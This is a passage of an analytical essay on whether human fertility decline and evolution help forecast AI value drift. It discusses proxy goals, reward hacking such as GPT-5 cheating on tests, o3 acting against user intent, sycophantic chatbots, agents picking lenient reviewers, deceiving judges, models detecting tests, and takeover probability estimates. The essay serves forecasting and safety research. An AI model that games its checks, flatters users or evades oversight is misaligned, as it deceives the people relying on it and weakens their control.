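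AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They use most of their computing power to train the system itself, and one experimental method with two levels of learning used only 10 to 40 times as much on the inner level as on the outer one. So Pope sees no untapped source of learning that could suddenly multiply an AI system's abilities as culture multiplied ours. Rapid progress could still come from AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reports that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors.

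Pope's other objection, which bears more directly on goals, is that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs that used the same code on different data. The usual analogy treats ancestral life as training and modern life as the moment when the trained system meets new situations, but a modern person has learned from modern experience since birth. So the difference between ancestral and modern behaviour doesn't show that a single trained system will change its behaviour when it meets something new.

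English births began to fall within about a year of the Bradlaugh–Besant trial, so couples who had grown up before it must have changed what they did. Many of the American women who took up the pill after 1957 were also already adults. In both cases, people who were already "trained" met a new option or norm, and their fitness fell as a result. However, they seem to have used the option to get more of what they already wanted, so these cases show a new option changing behaviour but are poor examples of goals learned in one setting failing in another.

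Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor match for AI training and offers a different analogy, in which a designer called Ev wants humans to have high fitness. Ev writes the brain's learning method and innate drives, tests the result in Africa 100,000 years ago, makes some adjustments, and then goes away until 2025.

| Human case | Usual comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the drives | Training | Developers writing the code and choosing the rewards |
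| A person's lifetime of learning | What the system does after training | Training, which may continue during use |
| Modern life, with its new options | Use in new situations | Long periods of work without close supervision |

Ev's humans did well in the test but later surprised her, mainly because they invented things that changed their own circumstances. Byrnes calls this a self-generated shift. An AI system that keeps producing new ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them would also change its own circumstances, so no test beforehand could include all the options it would later create. In most of the AI experiments so far, however, the researchers supplied the new option.

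The change of analogy is also somewhat reassuring, because AI developers need not be absent as Ev was for 100,000 years. Byrnes regards supervision as a major difference but doubts that people will keep up with systems that work quickly and on their own.

Pope goes further, concluding that evolution should play no part in AI forecasts. His reason is that we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is missing from AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison, since we can explain most past events and few of their causes apply directly to AI.

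Pope seems right about sudden growth in ability, because the explanation for the human case rests on a specific flaw that AI developers do not share. That argument does not cover the separation of proxy from target, which requires only that the two coincided during training and differed afterwards. AI agents that run past a coin to reach the end of a game level show that this can happen without a second layer of learning. But if AI experiments already establish the mechanism, the human case adds less to the argument than its supporters suggest. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that more relevant evidence now exists, even if its quality is still poor.

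### Do goals carry over less well than skills?

Some critics, including Beren Millidge and Pope, accept a loose analogy but still reject the conclusion. They argue, in Byrnes's summary, that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without any idea how to make one. An AI system could therefore learn people's preferences about things nobody can do yet, before it becomes able to do them itself.

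The disagreement is largely about how much people will stay involved. If they review each important discovery and say what they think of it, they can extend their preferences to new options as they arise. If a system works alone for months, it has to extend those preferences itself, and small errors have time to grow. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because people will have strong reasons to let AI systems work alone.

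Recent models do not settle the question. Between successive releases in 2026, capability rose and detected misbehaviour mostly fell, which is what Pope would expect. But Soares wrote in 2022 that AI systems would get better at tests of good behaviour before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. Because his forecast allows for good results right up to the failure, such results only slightly weaken it, and they don't support it either. Soares admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence that the theory predicts is already in. The theory therefore depends heavily on one historical case, which is weaker than it first appears.

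### Differences that change the forecast

Natural selection acts on humans once a generation and cannot anticipate anything, whereas AI developers can stop, look for a problem and retrain within weeks. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance than natural selection had. How much better depends on how well developers detect problems, since Anthropic found that retraining can remove misbehaviour from casual chats but leave it in complex tasks.

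**An AI system can know its target.** According to Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so selection could not have favoured people who wanted fitness as such. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope considers this a crucial difference from AI systems, which encounter human values throughout their training data. Training can then strengthen a goal that the system can already represent.

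People who learn about genetic fitness as adults don't start donating to sperm banks, so learning the target after drives have formed seems to change behavior very little. Knowing the target during training might change it much more. But a system that understands what its developers want can also understand how the scoring differs from it. For example, o3 told METR that its plan went against the user's intentions, but it had made the plan anyway.

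**Many copies of an AI model share one set of weights** (the numbers that training adjusts). Human populations vary, so some groups kept having large families long after others had stopped. That variety gave observers early cases to study, and selection can act on it. Copies of one AI model vary much less. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut whenever it has the chance, which happens in one task out of 1,000. If its copies carry out a million tasks a day, they will take the shortcut about 1,000 times on the first day, whereas the fall in human fertility spread slowly from country to country. But developers can also learn a lot about all the copies by testing one, and they can apply a successful correction to every copy at once.

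**People's drives may not have changed at all.** If births fell because people with the same old wants faced new options and circumstances, then the fall reveals a gap between drives and fitness that had always existed but had little effect, rather than value drift. This is encouraging because a tester can look for such a gap before the new option arrives, as researchers did by moving the coin. But a developer who confirmed that a system's goals had stayed the same would still have no guarantee that its behaviour would.

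Heylighen argues that animals evolved the urge to compete and dominate because they were selected for survival, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. He concludes that current systems have no goals of their own and no reason to seize control. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss the opposing view of Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to act on AI systems too and give them drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

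Heylighen's point is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will share animals' particular drives. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, whose argument applies to any proxy goal. Heylighen says that selection for usefulness makes chatbots flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. If so, the proxy of pleasing users has already diverged from the goal of helping them, and an urge to survive played no part in it.

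### What social spread would look like

The practice of having small families spread between nearby places with similar languages, probably in part because people learned from one another. Behaviour could spread among AI systems in a comparable way, with one system changing its behaviour because of what another did or wrote. Similar behaviour in two systems would not be enough to show this. Two copies of a model may take the same shortcut because they have the same weights, and two companies' models may do so because the companies made the same mistake in training.

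The most direct route is communication. Agents that share a forum, a code library or a set of working notes could pick up a trick from one another, much as English couples picked up an idea from the newspapers. dynomight worries about what would spread this way. Human culture sometimes supports fitness, as when parents teach their children to value family life. Among AI systems, which messages spread would depend on how often they were copied, and a message urging systems to copy their code to more servers might spread further than one urging them to obey.

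A habit can also pass between models more slowly, without any developer choosing it, if one model's outputs help to train the next. Pope compares human culture to this kind of training, in which each generation prepares better material for its successors.

AI systems that design their successors would create a third route, closer to inheritance than to gossip. In Harris's model, AI systems propose new designs, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. A standard result in evolutionary theory, the Price equation, splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

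change in average = effect of selection + average change between parent and offspring

Suppose half of a group of AI systems are honest, and people give honest ones twice as much computing power for producing successors. Selection alone would raise the honest share from 50% to 67%. But if 40% of the successors that honest systems design turn out dishonest, and dishonest systems never design honest ones, the honest share would be 0.67 × 0.6 = 40%. In biology, the change between parent and offspring is usually small because most mutations change little. Harris expects the change between an AI system and its successor to be large, because one round of redesign could replace almost everything. People could therefore favour a trait consistently and still see it decline.

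Harris also shows that if people judge the systems, and deceiving the judges makes a system more likely to produce successors, selection will favour both real ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task. This would help only if the task is hard to cheat on, and AI models have already found ways to cheat on many automated tests. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, so it covers only inheritance and cannot be used to predict how quickly a habit would spread between systems running at the same time.

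To measure that, researchers could give the same tasks to many copies of one model and let half of them read notes from agents that had found a shortcut. The other half would read notes of the same length with the shortcut left out. Any extra use of the shortcut in the first group would be due to the notes, just as the comparison between neighbouring Canadian women isolated the influence of ties to Britain. The researchers could then take the notes away and set tasks where that shortcut no longer works. Copies that went back to honest work would have learned about an option. If copies instead kept looking for other ways to cheat, even after further training on ordinary tasks, that would be some evidence of value drift.

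## Turning the evidence into a forecast of AI value drift

Birth records and tests of AI models do not add up to a date for AI value drift. They can still feed a forecast, as long as the forecaster works in an order that lets other people check each step:

1. Name the selection target and a behaviour that somebody can count.
2. List the new options that AI systems will probably get, and find out whether current systems already pursue what each one offers.
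3. Choose a clock.
4. Estimate the lag before systems make much use of an option, and then how fast its use spreads.
5. Allow for developers noticing the behaviour and correcting it.
6. Write down in advance what would change the estimate.

Suppose companies start letting coding agents choose which other AI system reviews their work. The target is code that does what the customer asked for, but training rewards a reviewer's approval, so an agent that pursues approval would benefit from picking a lenient reviewer. Researchers could measure how often agents do this by offering them two reviewers that differ only in how many faults they catch. If agents ignore the difference, the lenient reviewer will get half the work. If it gets 65%, agents are choosing it for its leniency in about 30% of tasks and splitting the other 70% evenly between the two reviewers.

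Researchers can take the second step by giving today's models the choice in a simulation, before any company offers it. The human case suggests this is worth doing, since the pill spread fast among Americans who already wanted small families, while free contraception changed little in Burkina Faso.

### Three possible clocks

Calendar years suit people who plan budgets or write laws, but AI does not improve by the same amount every year. Model generations suit the correction step, because developers mostly change a model's behaviour by releasing a new version. But companies decide what counts as a new version and when to release it.

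The third clock is a capability scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This clock works well for options that only a capable system can use. But cheating on tests can inflate the benchmark scores, and two models with the same index score may have been trained very differently.

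Forecasts based on calendar time, model releases and capability scores diverge when the three don't rise in proportion. Suppose agents chose reviewers for leniency in 5% of tasks at the start of a year and 20% at the end, and that in the same year there were four releases and capability scores rose 14 points. If the next year brings two releases and a 28-point rise, extending the trend gives 35% by calendar time, 27.5% by releases and 50% by capability. With enough past data, a forecaster can see which measure gives the steadiest rate of drift. Until then, it is safer to publish more than one forecast.

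### Rescaling 35 years of falling births to AI time

Among fertility declines that began between 1960 and 1990, those that have finished took 35 years on average. There are several ways to convert that figure to a timescale for AI, and the birth records don't show which is right. Thirty-five years is about 1.2 human generations. If each model release counts as a generation and releases come every four months, the AI equivalent is about five months. If the pace depends on thinking speed and AI systems think, say, 50 times as fast as people, it is about eight months. If the pace depends on how quickly human institutions adapt, it could still be decades.

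A fixed ratio between the lag and the length of the decline would help in forecasting AI drift, because it would hold on any timescale. The dates from Fernández-Villaverde and Guner don't show one. In Denmark, the lag between the fall in deaths and the fall in births was about half as long as the decline in births that followed. It was 1.7 times as long in Great Britain and roughly 1.9 times as long in Brazil. Even among humans, the length of the lag is a poor guide to how fast births then fall.

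### How many cases the human record contains

By 2016, births had begun to fall in 185 of 186 countries, which sounds like a very large sample. But births tended to start falling where nearby countries with similar languages had already led the way, and vaccines, contraceptives and aid programmes reached many countries at around the same time. If every pair of countries has the same correlation ρ, then n countries carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

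effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between countries is 0.1, 185 countries provide about as much evidence as 9.5 independent ones. If it is 0.3, they provide about as much as 3.3. Both correlations are assumptions, but even the lower one implies much less evidence than the number of countries suggests.

Similar causes are probably lowering fertility in different countries at different times. A model with one shared factor captures this pattern badly, which may explain why a finding by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick seems to suggest that the countries' declines are independent. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, they fitted such a model to 236 countries and found that the shared factor peaked in 1978 and that country-specific trends now drive the decline. But 219 of those trends are negative. If each trend were equally likely to go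 up or down regardless of the others, about 118 would be negative, and 219 would be almost impossible.

The fertility record may hold perhaps a dozen independent cases of how fast small families spread among people. It offers something closer to one case for judging whether proxy goals diverge from their targets in other kinds of mind, because all these countries contain the same species with much the same drives. Likewise, five AI models from one company, trained in similar ways, are not five independent tests.

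### How well demographers have done

Population forecasters also have to guess when a change will begin, how fast it will go and where it will end. They have made large errors on all three, even though they have more data than anyone forecasting AI.

The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) checks eight forecasts that the UN and the World Bank made in the 1970s and 1980s, for countries with at least 2.5 births per woman.

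| Years ahead | Average size of error (births per woman) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

The first row is the most instructive for AI. Forecasters were already off by 0.41 births at the start of the forecast because they did not know the current fertility rate. Someone who forecasts AI value drift from a poor measure of present behaviour also starts with an error.

**Onset.** Forecasts made in the 1970s missed the sharp fall in China's fertility that began around 1970 and accounted for at least 80% of the decline in developing regions at the time. The World Bank later assumed that fertility in countries where it had not yet declined would start to fall once life expectancy reached 50, or by 2005 at the latest. The National Research Council doubted that West and Middle Africa would follow so soon, because the last countries to start might be the most resistant. The Bank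 seems to have been closer on the start date, since by 2016 only Chad had not clearly begun. But fertility then fell more slowly in sub-Saharan Africa than it had elsewhere, as one would expect if these countries were more resistant.

In countries where women had 4.5 to 6.5 births at the start, the forecasts were too high by an average of 0.61 births per woman after 20 years. The pace of decline varied widely. Fertility took less than five years to fall by one birth per woman in China, and more than 15 in India. Forecasters are still revising their estimates. In 2024 the United Nations gave an 80% chance that world population would peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection has a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, whereas Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

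**Final level.** The US Census Bureau (2024) had assumed that South Korean fertility would stop falling and gradually recover. When no recovery came, the bureau dropped the assumption, estimated the 2024 rate at 0.68 births per woman and held it constant. The actual 2024 rate was 0.75, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*, and it has risen since. The rise may not last, but a forecaster who has just been wrong in one direction can easily overcorrect. The UN's median projection does include a recovery, to 1.30 births per woman by 2100, according to Population Connection's *UN population scenarios*.

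Forecasts of total world population look much better. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most UN figures, going back to 1968, were within 1% to 2% of later estimates and none was off by more than 5%. This is partly because errors for different regions cancelled out, and partly because population changes slowly, since most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. Accurate forecasts of the total are therefore little evidence that anyone can forecast the behaviour that drives it.

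### A worked forecast

Return to the coding agents that can choose their reviewer. New behaviours often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. One convenient version is

share of tasks = C × s ÷ (1 + 9^(1 − 2(x − L) ÷ T))

Here x is the number of index points the best models have gained since the option arrived. C is the ceiling, the share of tasks in which agents would eventually choose a reviewer for leniency if nobody intervened. s is the share of that behaviour left after correction. L is the lag, in points, before use reaches a tenth of its final level, and T is the number of further points before it reaches nine-tenths.

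| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth (points a year) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 14 is measured, the others are assumed |
| Lag L (points) | 28 | 14 | 7 | assumed |
| Spread T (points) | 28 | 14 | 7 | assumed |
| Ceiling C | 30% | 30% | 30% | assumed |
| Share left after correction s | 50% | 50% | 50% | assumed |

Even the measured input depends on the assumption that growth will continue at its past rate. The fourfold range for the spread is slightly wider than the difference between China and India, though nobody knows whether AI systems vary as much as countries do.

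In the middle case, the best models gain 28 points in two years. The exponent is then 1 − 2 × (28 − 14) ÷ 14 = −1, so the result is 0.30 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 13.5%.

| Time since the option arrived | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15.0% |
| 2 years | 0.5% | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| 3 years | 2.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

To find the input that matters most, we can start from the middle case and change one input at a time. For the ceiling, GPT-5's cheating rates on the short problems and large projects in ImpossibleBench give a rough range of 3% to 75%. For correction, the range runs from one-sixth, about the share of GPT-5's cheating that remained in one test when it could declare a task faulty, to 100%, which means correction fails completely. The GPT-5 figures measure a different behaviour, so using them here is another assumption.

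| Input changed | Result after 1 year | Result after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth (10 to 20) | 0.5% to 6.3% | 6.3% to 15.0% |
| Lag (28 to 7) | 0.02% to 7.5% | 1.5% to 14.8% |
| Spread (28 to 7) | 1.5% either way | 7.5% to 15.0% |
| Ceiling (3% to 75%) | 0.2% to 3.8% | 1.4% to 33.8% |
| Share left after correction (one-sixth to all) | 0.5% to 3.0% | 4.5% to 27.0% |

The lag affects the result most after one year, and the ceiling affects it most after two. A forecaster with a short horizon should therefore focus mainly on whether current models would use the option at once, while one with a longer horizon should focus on how often they would use it if nothing stopped them.

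Drift is also hard to detect early. When it affects 1.5% of tasks, the lenient reviewer gets 50.75% of the work instead of 50%, and researchers would need about 18,000 choices for that difference to be two standard errors from zero. When it affects 13.5%, they would need about 220. So a small test that finds nothing in the first year should hardly change the estimate. A simulation in which a new model picks the lenient reviewer on its first day should change it a lot, because it would imply almost no lag.

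### Published forecasts of AI goals and takeover

The most detailed public forecast of the goals AI systems will have is *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. It considers an imaginary system, Agent-3, that can do all the work of a research engineer. For each type of goal, Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each gave a probability that it would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several goals can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

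| Type of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Scoring well in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Although the three worked closely together, their estimates of how likely an AI is to end up with the goal of scoring well in training differ by a factor of ten. The argument for expecting that goal is that training will keep adjusting a system until it tries to get a high score. Against this, Kokotajlo points out that few people are obsessed with their own brain's reward signals, though drug addicts come closest.

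Kokotajlo also cites the human case to support the idea that AI systems learn proxy goals, but raises the good objection that the developers' intended goals would also score well in training, so a system might learn those instead. The timing is not based on fertility. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that an AI system's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single guess will probably be wrong.

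The scenario's title caused some confusion about its date. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as most forecasts of a lag do. The median is usually more useful for planning.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimates the risk of an AI takeover rather than predicting which goals AI will have. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thinks people might lose control during such rapid progress, and that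 developers would find it hard to stop, partly because others could steal their models. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, so this is a large change of mind.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), and reaching 50% would require about 21% a year. The figures are compatible because only the 10% estimate allows for some precautions.

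Christiano also thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to control superintelligence. If he's right, the worked forecast is too optimistic about later years, because it assumes that correction always removes half of the behaviour.

### Scoring behaviour and scoring values

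A forecast of behaviour is easy to score if the forecaster names the test and the date. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that agents will choose reviewers for leniency in at least 5% of tasks scores 0.04 if that happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

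Takeover forecasts are harder to learn from, even though Christiano's definition of takeover is clear enough. As quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, it requires that AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover within a year, another gives 1%, and the year passes without a takeover, somebody who had thought them equally credible should now favour the second by only 52 to 48. The 50% forecast may never be scored, because it no longer applies if companies take proactive steps. Takeover also differs from value drift. A system could seize control in pursuit of goals it has had since training, or its goals could change a great deal without its gaining any power.

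Nobody can observe values directly, so a forecast of value drift needs a stand-in test that people agree on beforehand. For the coding agents, researchers could test whether a later version of a model takes more shortcuts of other kinds than an earlier version on tasks with no choice of reviewer. The test has to cover many settings because a model may pursue different goals in different circumstances. All three *AI 2027* forecasters gave at least an 80% probability that Agent-3 would do so.

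Such tests also make mistakes, partly because models can detect when people are testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano raised this problem too. Suppose the chance of drift is 30%, and the test detects 60% of real cases but gives a false positive in 10% of the other cases. The chance of a positive result is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. After a positive result the chance of drift is 72%, and after a negative one it is still 16%. A forecaster should therefore publish the probability of drift separately from the probability of a positive test, because only the forecast of the test result can be scored.
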